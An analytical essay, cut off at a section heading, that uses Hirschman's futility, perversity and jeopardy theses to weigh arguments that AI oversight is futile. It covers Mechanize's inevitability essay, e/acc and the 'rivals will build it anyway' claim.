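# Futility arguments against AI oversight, and when they are warranted

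## What a futility argument claims

A futility argument against AI oversight is an argument that AI will turn out much the same with or without some attempt to check or limit it, such as a law, treaty or pause. Critics of the French Revolution, of wider voting rights and of the welfare state all used the same form of argument, which the economist Albert Hirschman named the "futility thesis" in 1988. In the debate about AI, it comes from two groups that agree on little else, those who want AI as fast as possible and those who expect it to end in disaster.

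AI oversight means the rules and institutions through which people outside a developer check or limit AI. Laws can ban a use outright, as the European Union's AI Act does for certain kinds of social scoring. Licensing requires companies to get permission before they go ahead. In China, for example, a company must file a security assessment with the internet regulator before it opens a chatbot to the public. Audits are carried out by outside examiners, and New York City requires employers who use software to screen job applicants to have it audited for bias. Under incident reporting rules, companies must tell a regulator what went wrong. Companies in the United States have had to report crashes involving automated driving systems since 2021. Chip controls limit access to compute, the chips and processing time that AI needs. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips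 to China since 2022. Treaties bind states, and one on AI and human rights, the Council of Europe's convention, opened for signature in 2024. In an agreed pause, all developers would stop at once. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4, but developers continued their work.

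Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most limits on it. Those who call oversight futile think nobody can hold the technology back, a view the start-up Mechanize set out in an essay. Doom-leaning people think AI is more likely than not to end in catastrophe on its present course. Some, like the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in a 2022 post, have judged the available measures too late or too weak. Neither camp has to believe oversight is futile. An accelerationist who lobbies hard against a bill presumably expects it to have an effect, and many doom-leaning people campaign for a treaty.

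### Hirschman's three theses

In the 1980s, while American conservatives were attacking the welfare state, Hirschman, an economist known for his work on development in Latin America, began to study how people argue against reform. *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman, 1988), his Tanner lecture at the University of Michigan, starts from the sociologist T. H. Marshall's account of Western history as a widening of citizenship: civil rights in the eighteenth century, the vote in the nineteenth and welfare in the twentieth. Hirschman saw a counter-attack after each advance, and found the same few arguments recurring. He set them out in the lecture and then in a book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991).

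He attributed the repetition to the fact that the public usually approves of a reform's goal. Opponents therefore endorse the goal, sincerely or not, and argue that the means will fail. The AI debate is similar. Almost nobody argues for unsafe AI, and the disagreement is over whether a given rule would make AI safer.

Hirschman sorted the arguments into three theses. Perversity is the claim that a reform will have the opposite of its intended effect, as when critics of the English Poor Laws said that relief increased the number of poor people. Futility is the claim that the change will be cosmetic and leave the "deep" structures of society as they were. In his 1991 book, Hirschman also puts this as the attempt failing to "make a dent," a phrase Auerbach quotes in *Albert O. Hirschman*. Jeopardy is the claim that a reform might work but would endanger some earlier achievement. Opponents of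 a wider franchise, for instance, feared that it would threaten individual liberty.

The book's chapter on futility (in Spanish in Hirschman (2021), *La retórica reaccionaria*) opens with Alexis de Tocqueville on the French Revolution. Tocqueville thought the Revolution had changed much less than its friends and enemies supposed, because the monarchy had already built a good part of what the revolutionaries took credit for, especially centralised administration. The chapter then turns to the Italian social theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto, who wrote as the vote was spreading. They held that a small elite rules under any constitution, so if everybody gets the vote, the elite will simply learn to manage elections. The chapter ends with the welfare state. A blog essay, *Thoughts on Albert O. Hirschman's The Rhetoric of Reaction (1991)* (2013), describes the version Hirschman found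 in the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued that money voted for the poor ends up with the middle class because the middle class has the most votes and people vote for themselves.

These arguments differ a good deal in quality. Tocqueville was describing a finished event, so a historian can check the archives for what the old monarchy had in place. Stigler named a mechanism and a quantity, so an economist can trace who received the money. Mosca and Pareto instead proposed a law of all societies and concluded from it that the reform would fail, without examining the reform itself. In a reply to a reader, *Thoughts on Albert O. Hirschman's The Rhetoric of Reaction (1991)* identifies this move from a particular case to a general law of social life as the one Hirschman mostly resists. The same move is worth watching for in arguments about AI. Someone can check the claim that "this licensing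 rule will fail because the models it covers are already free to download", but can't check "technology always wins" in any way that bears on the rule.

Hirschman also thought that the perversity and futility arguments are hard to reconcile. Welfare payments can't tempt the poor out of work if the middle class receives all the money. A review in the conservative magazine Chronicles disputes this, with some reason. Part of the money may reach poor people and distort their choices without lifting them out of poverty, while administrators absorb much of the rest and the very worst off get nothing. The two arguments contradict each other only in their strongest forms. But people do switch between them, and Auerbach observes that futility is often a fallback once the claim of harm has failed. Someone who says that an AI law will cripple the industry and then, when pressed, that it will change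 nothing has made two claims and needs evidence for both.

### Reformers use the same arguments

A footnote in the 1988 lecture concedes that these arguments aren't exclusive to conservatives, since whoever is out of power will use perversity and futility arguments against whoever is in power. A reader's comment on the 2013 blog essay gives an example from the American left, the argument that abortion restrictions won't reduce abortions because women will travel or find illegal providers. The lecture also mentions the paradox in Lampedusa's novel *The Leopard*, that everything must change so that everything can stay the same, and remarks that revolutionaries have used it even more eagerly than conservatives, to argue that mere reform fails. The doom-leaning version of futility is somewhat similar. A person who thinks that only a complete halt would count sees an incident-reporting law as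 mere reform, much as a revolutionary saw land reform.

By the end of the work, this symmetry had started to bother Hirschman. According to Santiago Gerchunoff's prologue to *La retórica reaccionaria*, Hirschman finished the manuscript and then asked to replace "reaction" in the title with "intransigence", but the American editor refused, saying the word would puzzle readers. Hirschman made the request because he had written an unplanned chapter on the progressive counterparts of his three theses, which he lists in a later essay for The American Prospect. The counterpart of perversity is the claim that disaster is close and any action is better than none. The counterpart of jeopardy is the claim that all good reforms support one another. The counterpart of futility is the claim that history is on the reformers' side, so people should adopt the reform because opposing it is useless.

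Accelerationists combine two arguments that Hirschman described, the conservative claim that society will not change and the progressive claim that nothing can stop it from changing. They agree with the progressives that change is unstoppable, in this case the advance of AI, but reach the conservative conclusion about rules, which is that resisting AI with them is futile. Their futility claim therefore rests on a forecast about history. Hirschman advised his own side to stop making such forecasts, which he thought appeal to anxiety and fear when they should appeal to reason.

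The historian Jerry Z. Muller called Hirschman's *The Rhetoric of Reaction* a "rhetoric of recrimination" in 1991, and the following year the French sociologist Raymond Boudon asked in the journal *Le Débat* whether rhetoric is reactionary at all. Hirschman answered Boudon in the same issue, and drew on that answer for *The Rhetoric of Reaction — Two Years Later* (1993). In the version published in *The American Prospect*, he advises reformers instead of rebutting his critics. He says reformers should learn the three objections, take them seriously, and look for the real dangers in their own proposals, because their opponents will be quick to spot those dangers.

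One example in that essay applies almost directly to AI. When American policymakers were considering a scheme to deduct child support from absent fathers' wages, a memorandum listed the many ways it might go wrong. Fathers might take jobs off the books, press for abortions, or move to another state under a new name. Hirschman thought the list was worth having, but added that we learn very little about how common such reactions will be by imagining them. Similarly, a list of ways a developer could dodge an audit shows that evasion is possible, but the futility claim holds only if evasion is general.

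### A definition, and four blanks to fill

Hirschman's wording is loose enough to cover anything from "this will do nothing" to "this will do less than you hope". For AI oversight it pays to be stricter. Take the chance that the aim comes about if the measure is in force, and call it *p*₁. Take the chance that the aim comes about without the measure, and call it *p*₀. The effect of the measure is

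*p*₁ − *p*₀

and a futility claim is the claim that this difference is close to zero.

The chance *p*₀ is for a world that develops without the measure, which is different from the situation on the day before the measure began. If AI accidents rise from 100 a year to 150 after an audit law takes effect, but would have reached 200 without it, the law is working, even though a chart of yearly accidents would seem to show the opposite.

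The difference can also be near zero for more than one reason. The rule may change nothing, because everyone evades it or because other developers do what the restrained ones don't. Or it may do equal amounts of good and harm. God of the Machine's *Jeopardy, Perversity, Futility* (2006), a blog post critical of Hirschman, gives an example from gun control, where a fall in the number of homeowners who accidentally shoot themselves might be offset by a rise in the number shot by robbers. A regulator who learns that a rule has two large effects that cancel can try to keep the good one and remove the harmful one, which isn't possible if the rule has no effects.

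"Regulating AI is futile" has no definite truth value under this definition, because it leaves four things blank.

One part of a futility claim is the measure said to be futile. "Regulation" covers both a chip export ban and an accident report form, and we can learn little about the ban from evidence about the form. Measures also interact, so showing that each is futile alone doesn't show that they are futile together. For example, a licence for large training runs may do nothing if the regulator can't find the chips, and a chip register may do nothing if no rule applies to the chips it lists, but the two together may do a lot.

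Nobody can classify or test an objection until someone has said what the measure is for. The gun-control post also illustrates this. The argument that disarming homeowners will embolden criminals is a perversity argument if the reformer wants less crime, and a jeopardy argument if the reformer wants fewer household accidents. God of the Machine treats this as a fault in Hirschman's categories, but it is better read as a rule for using them. An export control, for example, might be hopeless as a way to keep a rival country from ever building advanced AI but quite good as a way to make it build less this decade.

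The actor matters because the same rule has different effects depending on who adopts it. A training limit adopted only by Norway would probably not affect the world's most capable models. The same limit adopted by both the United States and China would cover most of the companies that train such models. Naming the actor also resolves some apparent contradictions. A critic may say that an American law would badly slow American companies but would not change the global outcome. These claims are consistent because they concern different actors and aims, but the second depends on a further premise about what everyone else would do.

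Finally, whether a rule seems futile depends on the time span considered. Suppose a rule's only effect is to delay some dangerous capability from 2030 to 2032. The rule determines whether the capability exists in 2031 but has no effect on whether it exists in 2050. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what people would do with the two years, and calling the rule futile doesn't answer that question.

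The definition rightly gives no number for "close to zero", because the threshold depends on the stakes and on how burdensome the oversight is. Lowering the chance of a bad film recommendation by a tenth of a percentage point is negligible, but the same reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that kills millions would justify a fair amount of administrative work.

Even a correct futility claim is a rather weak reason to oppose something. In *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, a review of the book, the political theorist John Dunn (1991) argues that telling people an attractive action will have no important consequences deters them far less than telling them it will have nasty ones. In the 2013 blog essay, a former Amnesty International canvasser recalls people who wouldn't sign a petition because it couldn't make a difference, and wonders why they chose not to sign if the result was the same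 either way. A critic of oversight can answer that it uses up money, attention and political goodwill that might do more elsewhere, but that is a second premise and needs its own support. A critic who worries that a useless rule will lull people into carelessness is arguing perversity rather than futility.

### Futile, perverse, insufficient, infeasible

An invented example helps to distinguish these. A country proposes to require a licence for training any AI model above a certain amount of compute, and getting the licence depends on passing outside safety tests. The aim is to reach 2040 without an AI catastrophe. Suppose the chance of this is 30% without the rule. Five critics might hold the following beliefs.

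| The critic's claim | Chance of a good outcome without the rule | Chance with the rule | What else the critic believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futile | 30% | 30% | Developers move abroad or evade the tests |
| Perverse | 30% | 25% | Training moves to places with worse safety practice |
| Insufficient | 30% | 33% | The rule helps, and catastrophe remains likely |
| Jeopardy | 30% | 40% | The rule would end open academic research |
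| Infeasible | 30% | 45% if adopted | The legislature has a 1% chance of passing it |

Pessimists about AI are the most likely to confuse the futile row with the insufficient one. When the chance of failure is 70%, a rule that lowers it to 67% feels like nothing, but insufficient measures add up, unlike futile ones. The rule in the table removes about 4% of the remaining chance of failure (3 points out of 70). Ten independent measures that each did the same would raise the chance of a good outcome from 30% to about 55%, whereas ten futile measures of the separate kind would leave it at 30%. Someone who dismisses insufficient measures as futile misses this combined gain, though it would probably be smaller in practice because real measures overlap.

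Infeasibility is a judgment about politics, not about what the measure would do in force. The two are easy to confuse because a campaign is also an action with its own effect. Suppose a year of campaigning would raise the rule's chance of adoption from 1% to 2%. The campaign's expected benefit is then one hundredth of the rule's 15-point benefit, or 0.15 of a point. It's reasonable to call the campaign close to futile and still think the rule excellent. A bad accident or a change of government can also make an infeasible measure feasible overnight, but it won't make an ineffective measure work.

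Hirschman's treatment of perversity suggests that cases in the perverse row should be rarer than people think. He accepted in the lecture that perverse effects occur, but argued that side effects more often reduce a benefit than cancel it. His example was compulsory seat belts, which may make some drivers careless enough to cause accidents but are most unlikely to raise the number of deaths. He also argued that policymakers who proceed by small repeated steps tend to notice perverse effects and correct them. This argument is weaker for AI if, as many doom-leaning people fear, the first serious failure leaves no chance to correct anything.

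The nirvana fallacy is a closely related error, in which someone rejects a measure because it falls short of an unavailable ideal. The economist Harold Demsetz supplied the name in 1969, when he criticized colleagues for comparing real institutions with perfect ones instead of with other real ones. An everyday example is "people will still drive drunk, so the campaign is pointless", and an example from AI policy is "somebody will train a model in secret, so licensing is pointless". In both cases, the speaker concludes that the measure makes no difference because it won't stop everyone.

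The AI version has a better defence than the drunk-driving one, however. Drunk drivers do harm roughly in proportion to their number, so halving them is plainly worth it, whereas some people think one reckless AI developer would be enough to ruin everybody. Even then, partial coverage can help a great deal. Suppose there are twenty developers, and each independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none does is about 12%. A rule that stops ten of them, with nobody else taking up their work, raises it to about 35%. But if each developer has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of escape is practically nil with either twenty developers or ten, and the rule is futile. So the critic also has to believe that those outside the rule are nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, or that they will take over the work of those inside it.

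### Recognising the argument does not refute it

Applying one of the three labels to an argument does not answer it, though Hirschman gave some encouragement to people who treat the labels as answers. In a passage that God of the Machine quotes, he wrote that he wanted to establish "some presumption" that the standard reactionary reasoning is frequently faulty, partly because people use it so routinely and partly because it flatters them.

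The blog's objection is that Hirschman's categories are too broad for this, because an opponent who can't argue perversity, futility or jeopardy has little left to say. A commenter on the post reasons that a policy either works or doesn't, and either has ruinous side effects or doesn't. Only one of the four combinations is a good policy, and Hirschman's three theses cover the other three. On this view, the arguments keep turning up because people keep objecting to policies, some of which are bad.

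That seems right about repetition alone, but it doesn't dispose of the point about flattery. Suppose that opponents of a rule call it futile 90% of the time when it is futile, and 80% of the time when it would work, because the argument is handy and makes them sound worldly. Someone who initially thought futility 50% likely should move to about 53% on hearing the argument. The opponents' assertion is therefore very weak evidence. Suspicion about why people make a claim can cancel the evidence of their making it, but it doesn't make futility any less likely, so the listener still has to examine the premises.

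In *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied Hirschman's three theses to current critics of reform, including critics of "nudges", small changes to the way governments present choices to people. Sunstein allowed that evidence sometimes supports such criticism but called much of it "evidence-free speculations". Two of the critics, the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, replied in *The rhetoric of reaction extended* (2023) that including their paper in this group was itself "a rather striking rhetorical move". They also pointed out that Hirschman had been writing about powerful interests resisting vast changes like the welfare state, not academics doubting a policy tool. Applying Hirschman's labels to critics of nudges doesn't settle whether nudges work, which is a question for trials.

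Warnings of AI catastrophe deserve the same restraint. Accelerationists can dismiss them as the "impending disaster" argument, which Hirschman thought reformers could most easily do without, but disasters do sometimes happen. The reviewer in Chronicles gives the example of Chiang Kai-shek, who failed to carry out land reform in mainland China and ended up in exile on Taiwan. Dunn wrote that people readily misapply both families of argument, the reactionary and the progressive, but that both can also carry warnings of the greatest urgency. He added that a bias for hope has no more intellectual merit than a bias for despair.

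Hirschman knew from experience that refuting a claim takes evidence as well as suspicion. In 1936 Colombia passed a land reform, Law 200, meant to turn tenants into owners. Most local accounts said it had backfired because landlords responded by evicting their tenants. Hirschman grew suspicious because conservatives and radicals alike repeated this so automatically. He went through the historical record and came away certain that critics had defamed the law, which had produced several useful results.

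## The argument that AI development cannot be stopped

On 6 October 2025 Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, published the fullest statement of the accelerationist futility claim. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these "only delay the inevitable". They argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone decides now, and that these technologies include AI that can do every human job.

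Their view is a form of technological determinism, a label that covers two separate ideas. The first is that technology shapes society, and the second is that technology follows a course society can't change. *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist's reply to the Mechanize essay, defends the first. For example, rice takes shared irrigation while wheat suits family farms, and societies differ according to which they grow. A person can believe this and still think people have some say in which technologies they get, and when. The futility claim needs the second, stronger idea.

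Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions, which fixes the order in which they come.
2. Human choice matters little, because independent inventors and isolated societies arrive at the same things.
3. People never forgo a technology that offers large, quick advantages and has no good substitute.
4. AI that can replace workers entirely is such a technology.
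5. Therefore people will build it, whatever anyone does to prevent it.

### Does the order of inventions leave room for choice?

Inventions have prerequisites. Nobody could have made a telescope before people learned to grind lenses. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025), the most detailed reply to the essay, accepts this but denies that prerequisites determine what people invent next. At any moment many inventions are within reach, and if ten of them don't depend on one another, people could make them in any of 3,628,800 orders. Drago's example is computer security, where people can develop defensive tools before offensive ones. Likewise, AI researchers could develop a better test for dangerous behaviour before or after a more capable model. People who want to speed up protective technologies relative to harmful ones call this approach differential technological development.

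Prerequisites also aren't enough to produce an invention. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* distinguishes two requirements, technical possibility and a market. Laws can't make an invention technically possible, but they routinely affect its market through subsidies, taxes, liability and bans. The first premise is therefore true in the sense that some things must come before others, but the stronger claim that only one sequence is possible is unsupported.

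### What simultaneous invention shows

The evidence for the second premise starts with coincidences in the history of invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each built a jet engine in the late 1930s. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

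Scholars have collected such cases for a century. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 150 in 1922, and the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961, according to Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* Barnett and colleagues quote Merton's conclusion that multiple discovery is the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

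A list of discoveries that several people made independently can't show how common such discoveries are, because it leaves out everything that only one person discovered. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?*, in New Things Under the Sun, looks for studies that count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If the respondents were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten on a given project was about 2.5%. A later study of structural biology, a field in which nearly every team deposits its results in one database, found overlapping work on 2.9% of proteins. Clancy's estimate for American patents is far lower, at around 0.02% of successful applications.

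These rates imply a good deal of slack. Suppose that a researcher drops an idea and that the chance of somebody else publishing it stays at 2% to 3% a year. The chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is then between

0.97²⁰ ≈ 54% and 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

so most dropped ideas would stay dropped for two decades. Clancy warns that this treats all ideas alike. Duplication is much more common when researchers can see in advance that a discovery will be important, because several teams then chase it at once.

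That qualification supports Mechanize's argument. Merton's general law looks wrong, but human-level AI is one of the clearest examples of an idea known to be big. If one company stopped pursuing it, others would obviously continue.

It is less clear what the coincidences imply about timing. Barnett and colleagues infer from the chip-maker Nvidia's revenues that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), by the journalist Garrison Lovely in The Guardian, gives an opposite example. The compute needed to train OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2 existed more than a decade before anyone used it to train such a model, because nobody knew it was worth doing. Similarly, Potter writes in an article excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily that the science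 and technology behind the maser, the forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. Potter suspects that such waits are common. So an invention can quickly follow once its prerequisites exist, but it doesn't have to. For AI, one prerequisite is an enormous stock of chips, which exists only because companies decided to pay for it and governments let them.

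The inference from simultaneous invention has a further gap. Hall and Héroult worked in different countries but in much the same scientific and commercial world. Their coincidence shows that the result didn't depend on which person did the work, but not that it would have been the same under different laws or funding, because those were roughly the same for both men. A rule about AI changes the conditions for everyone it covers, so the relevant evidence comes from cases where conditions changed.

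Clancy describes two cases in which political conflict separated researchers. After the First World War broke out, scientists' citations of papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' paper titles grew less alike with each year of war. During the Cold War, the work of Soviet and American mathematicians also diverged. When contact resumed around 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on a kind of problem that had stumped him for twenty years. It isn't clear how much this divergence mattered to mathematics as a whole, but it suggests that a political event that changes who talks to whom can change the direction of research for years or decades.

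### What isolated societies show

Barnett and colleagues' second kind of evidence deals with this problem better because it compares societies that shared almost nothing. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been separate from the Old World for more than 10,000 years, yet they had irrigated farming, a concept of zero, street grids and a bureaucracy that collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues infer that problems often have only one efficient solution.

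Drago's counterexample is the wheel, which the essay includes among the things that all separate civilisations developed. Mesoamericans knew about wheels and put them on children's toys, but they didn't build carts. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one more than sixty miles long, and carried goods along them on foot. Historians often explain the absence of carts by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago thinks that explanation fails, since people can push carts and barrows themselves, and Andean peoples had llamas but used them to carry packs rather than pull carts.

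The wheel gives each side some support. It was invented twice, as Mechanize would predict, but people used it differently each time, and most AI oversight is about use.

The comparison also works only at a very coarse scale. Writing appeared in Mesoamerica more than two thousand years after it appeared in Mesopotamia. Someone looking back over ten millennia can fairly call that convergence, but a theory that can be off by two thousand years does not help a legislator who wants to know what a law will do by 2035. Drago similarly argues that if every late arrival counts as convergence, no historical record could ever count against the theory.

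### Technologies that nobody gives up

In the third step, Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim. They admit that regulation has held back nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal, oil and gas do the same job at a similar price. They say the real test is a technology with unique capabilities, and give nuclear weapons as an example, along with failed attempts to control the printing press, machinery exports and encryption. They conclude that where a technology's advantages are quick and overwhelming, "efforts to prevent its development will fail".

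The premise that AI development cannot be stopped is the most important one and the hardest to test. Human cloning seems to contradict it. The essay says cloning appears to be "a genuine counterexample", but argues that restraint so far tells us little, because cloning would take decades or centuries to bring benefits and has been feasible for only about one generation. That may be right about cloning, but it gives defenders of the premise another way to dismiss counterexamples. If people held back a technology, a defender can reply that it had substitutes or that its benefits were slow, and if neither reply works, that people will give in later. Drago calls the position unfalsifiable for this reason, and says that Mechanize infers how useful technologies are from the order in which they arrived.

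In principle, somebody could repair this argument by defining in advance how large an advantage counts as overwhelming and how soon counts as quick, then scoring past technologies without looking at whether people had restrained them. Neither Mechanize nor its critics have done this. It would be difficult in any case, because nobody can measure the advantages of a technology that people chose not to develop. We know how powerful printing was because people used it, but if a ban stopped a technology early enough, we would have no evidence that the technology was hard to resist.

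Lovely disputes this premise by listing restraints that held, and challenges the reading of nuclear weapons, since governments gave up most of the roughly three dozen weapons programmes. Drago's main example is renewable energy. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, but governments and investors paid to develop one while it was still uneconomic. Mechanize could reply that this fits its exception, because the substitute now exists. But it would then be conceding that policy can create a substitute, and so move a technology out of the class that nobody can resist.

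The premise also assumes that humanity will remain about as bad at coordinating as it has been. Every case on Mechanize's list comes from a world of rival states with little ability to check on each other, so the record would be a poorer guide if that ability improved. This objection is weaker in practice because international institutions tend to change over many decades, while AI is advancing by the month. Better coordination would probably have to come from deliberate effort in the next few years.

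### Is AI such a technology?

To support the fourth premise, Barnett and colleagues compare two ways of cleaning rooms. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only the room they are standing in, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They argue that the same logic applies to almost every job, so AI that helps workers will lose out to AI that replaces them, and any nation that refuses to adopt AI will fall far behind.

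Drago accepts that the pressure is real but thinks AI that assists people might compete with AI that replaces them. There are far more individuals who would buy assistive tools than companies looking to automate their staff, so the makers of these tools could learn from customers faster and cut costs, as solar panel makers did. He admits he can't guarantee this. His case also relied partly on AI agents being clumsy in 2025, and that part has weakened as agents have improved.

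In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2024) questions the advantage itself. He cites a July 2024 report in The Economist that AI had so far had almost no economic impact. A report that old is very weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. His smartphone example has held up better. Americans treated smartphones as a fact of life for about fifteen years, and then school districts began to ban them after data on harm to teenagers came in. The districts could do this even though smartphones remained in use elsewhere.

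Lovely points out that a company gains when it replaces its workers with software, but a government also has to care about employment and social stability, so it may not want this to happen widely. This weakens the inference that nations can't resist AI because it is profitable for firms. Governments still face military pressure and the fear of falling behind other countries.

Even so, the fourth premise is fairly plausible. AI probably offers large advantages with no close substitute, and a country that refused it altogether would lose a lot. But a country that regulated AI wouldn't necessarily lose as much. Suppose that AI adds ten percentage points to a country's yearly growth, and that safety tests and audits reduce that gain by one point. The country still gains nine points by adopting AI with the rules in place. Its incentive to drop the rules is to regain the one point and avoid whatever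 it would lose if a rival got ahead.

### How much oversight the argument reaches

Barnett and colleagues conclude only that forgoing the technology entirely seems to be beyond us. "Delaying or regulating its use may be possible", they write. Even if they are right, their argument shows only that a permanent worldwide ban on AI that can replace all human workers is futile. It doesn't apply to an incident-reporting law or a licence that depends on safety tests, because neither is meant to keep AI from existing. It also doesn't show that a pause is futile, since the purpose of a pause is delay, which they accept may be possible.

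Delaying a technology can be worth a lot even if it is certain to arrive, but the essay considers only whether it can be prevented forever. Suppose advanced AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives in 2030 and a 10% chance if it arrives in 2040, after ten more years of safety research. A rule that causes this delay halves the risk. Lovely likewise argues that it really matters whether people build human-level AI in five, 20 or 100 years.

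How a change happens can matter as much as when it happens. *Water Above the Ocean* argues that Britain was bound to lose its empire because it was too small to run one for ever. But Canada and Australia took over power gradually, whereas independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Mechanize's example of the jet engine is more ordinary. Whittle and von Ohain's work suggests that somebody was going to build one around 1940, but it has no bearing on whether airlines would later need a certificate to fly passengers in jets.

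Mechanize's own predictions also leave much to be decided by law. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett estimated about a two in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within a hundred years. The company has argued elsewhere that most people will still live well, because governments already redistribute income on a massive scale. If so, the outcome for ordinary people depends on taxes and welfare programmes, which legislatures can change even if the technology is inevitable.

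The essay then argues that full automation is desirable, mainly because it would bring medical cures and abundance sooner, and it closes with a job advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." Drago and Lovely both ask why anyone would recruit for, or argue for, something inevitable. This isn't quite a contradiction, since a person can be sure that a cure is coming and still work to get it a year earlier. But it does mean that effort changes the date, and if one company's engineers can bring the date forward, a law that binds many companies can presumably push it back. The best reply is that a single firm can speed up development, whereas slowing it down takes nearly everybody. That reply is a claim about replaceability, so it needs evidence about what other developers would do, which the length of the tech tree doesn't provide.

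Mechanize has a commercial interest in this argument. Drago says the company needs talented engineers to believe it, and Eisikovits advises readers to notice who is claiming inevitability and why. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* says venture capitalists like deterministic predictions in sales pitches, so investors may encourage such claims too. Mechanize's interest makes its word weak evidence for the argument but has no bearing on whether the premises are true. Drago also has a stake, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds the kind of AI he recommends.

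### Shorter versions

Most people encounter the argument in a much shorter form. Lovely quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", deliberately echoing Robert Oppenheimer. Taken literally, the claim is false, as cloning shows, and Altman gave no premises that anyone could check.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that formed around posts from 2022. Its best-known figure, the former Google quantum computing engineer Guillaume Verdon, posted as Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him. The movement's manifesto, which Lovely quotes, says that the engine of technology and capital "cannot be stopped" and that "going back is not an option". Santiago Cortés reports in *E/acc rising* that the manifesto also calls on followers to "maximize the probability" of a future it calls the technocapital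 singularity. Followers could not make that future more likely if it were already certain, so the call makes sense only if the engine could at least stall.

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) give more of the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue from thermodynamics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy, including life, intelligence and capitalism. Even if that is sound physics, it can't settle questions of policy. France and Germany are subject to the same laws of thermodynamics, but France gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors and Germany has shut all of its reactors down.

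They make three objections to regulation. The first is that it is "practically impossible" for anyone at the top to control a complex, shifting society accurately, which is a futility claim about steering. The second is that such control is counter-productive in the long run, which is closer to a perversity claim. The third is that over-regulation "slows down progress", which is a complaint about an effect it really has. The three can be consistent if regulators can slow technology but not direct it. In that case, however, regulation isn't futile for anyone who wants to slow AI down.

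The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is often mentioned alongside e/acc, and his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) lists Beff Jezos among the "patron saints" of his cause. But his argument against slowing AI is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls deaths that AI would have prevented a form of murder, a charge that makes sense only if deceleration is possible.

Andreessen himself supplies evidence against the futility argument. He recalls that President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear power plants by the year 2000, and he blames their absence on bad ideas that "effectively outlawed" nuclear fission. He may be wrong about the cause or the harm, but he clearly believes that rules and public fear kept a valuable technology small for half a century. He also quotes the physicist David Deutsch as saying that the future is "open, not predetermined".

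## The argument that rivals will build it anyway

A rule that slows one company or country does little to slow AI if others do the same work instead. In the United States, this argument is usually "if we don't build it, China will". Some people mean that the outcome will be the same whether or not America holds back, which is a futility claim. Others mean that the outcome will be worse if America holds back, because China is less careful, which is a perversity claim. The futility claim fails if American restraint would delay anything that matters, and the perversity claim fails if Chinese developers are about as careful as American ones.

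### Who makes which claim

Liu Shengyu, an engineer at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, makes one of the clearest futility arguments. He writes the code that makes AI models run efficiently on chips, and he expects AI to do this as well as he does within a year. In a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he says he carries on because, even if he slacked off or sabotaged training, "other companies' models would develop all the same" and end his career anyway. That is probably right for one engineer among thousands. But Liu also says he stays at DeepSeek because it gives its models away, which might make it a little less likely that a few companies end up controlling the best AI. So he thinks his employer affects who gets to use AI, even though he can't affect whether somebody builds it.

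American leaders rarely claim that restraint would change nothing. When President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026, he said that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", as The Straits Times reported in *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). If America could lose its lead by slowing down, then slowing down would have an effect. Trump's argument is a jeopardy claim, since the lead is something America already has.

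Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes the perversity claim. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that developers slow down, but not so much that China takes the lead. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he warns that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Alignment risks are the dangers of AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. He adds that even if the Chinese projects avoid those risks, China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily. This second warning is a jeopardy claim, because the harm is different from the one the slowdown is meant to prevent.

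John Strand, who owns a security firm, comes closer to making a futility argument. In TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, he says that as long as America and China both have enormous reasons to keep going, calls for a slowdown "don't have much bite". He is talking about restrictions that one company or country adopts alone, and he thinks joint ones could work.

### Glover's bandits

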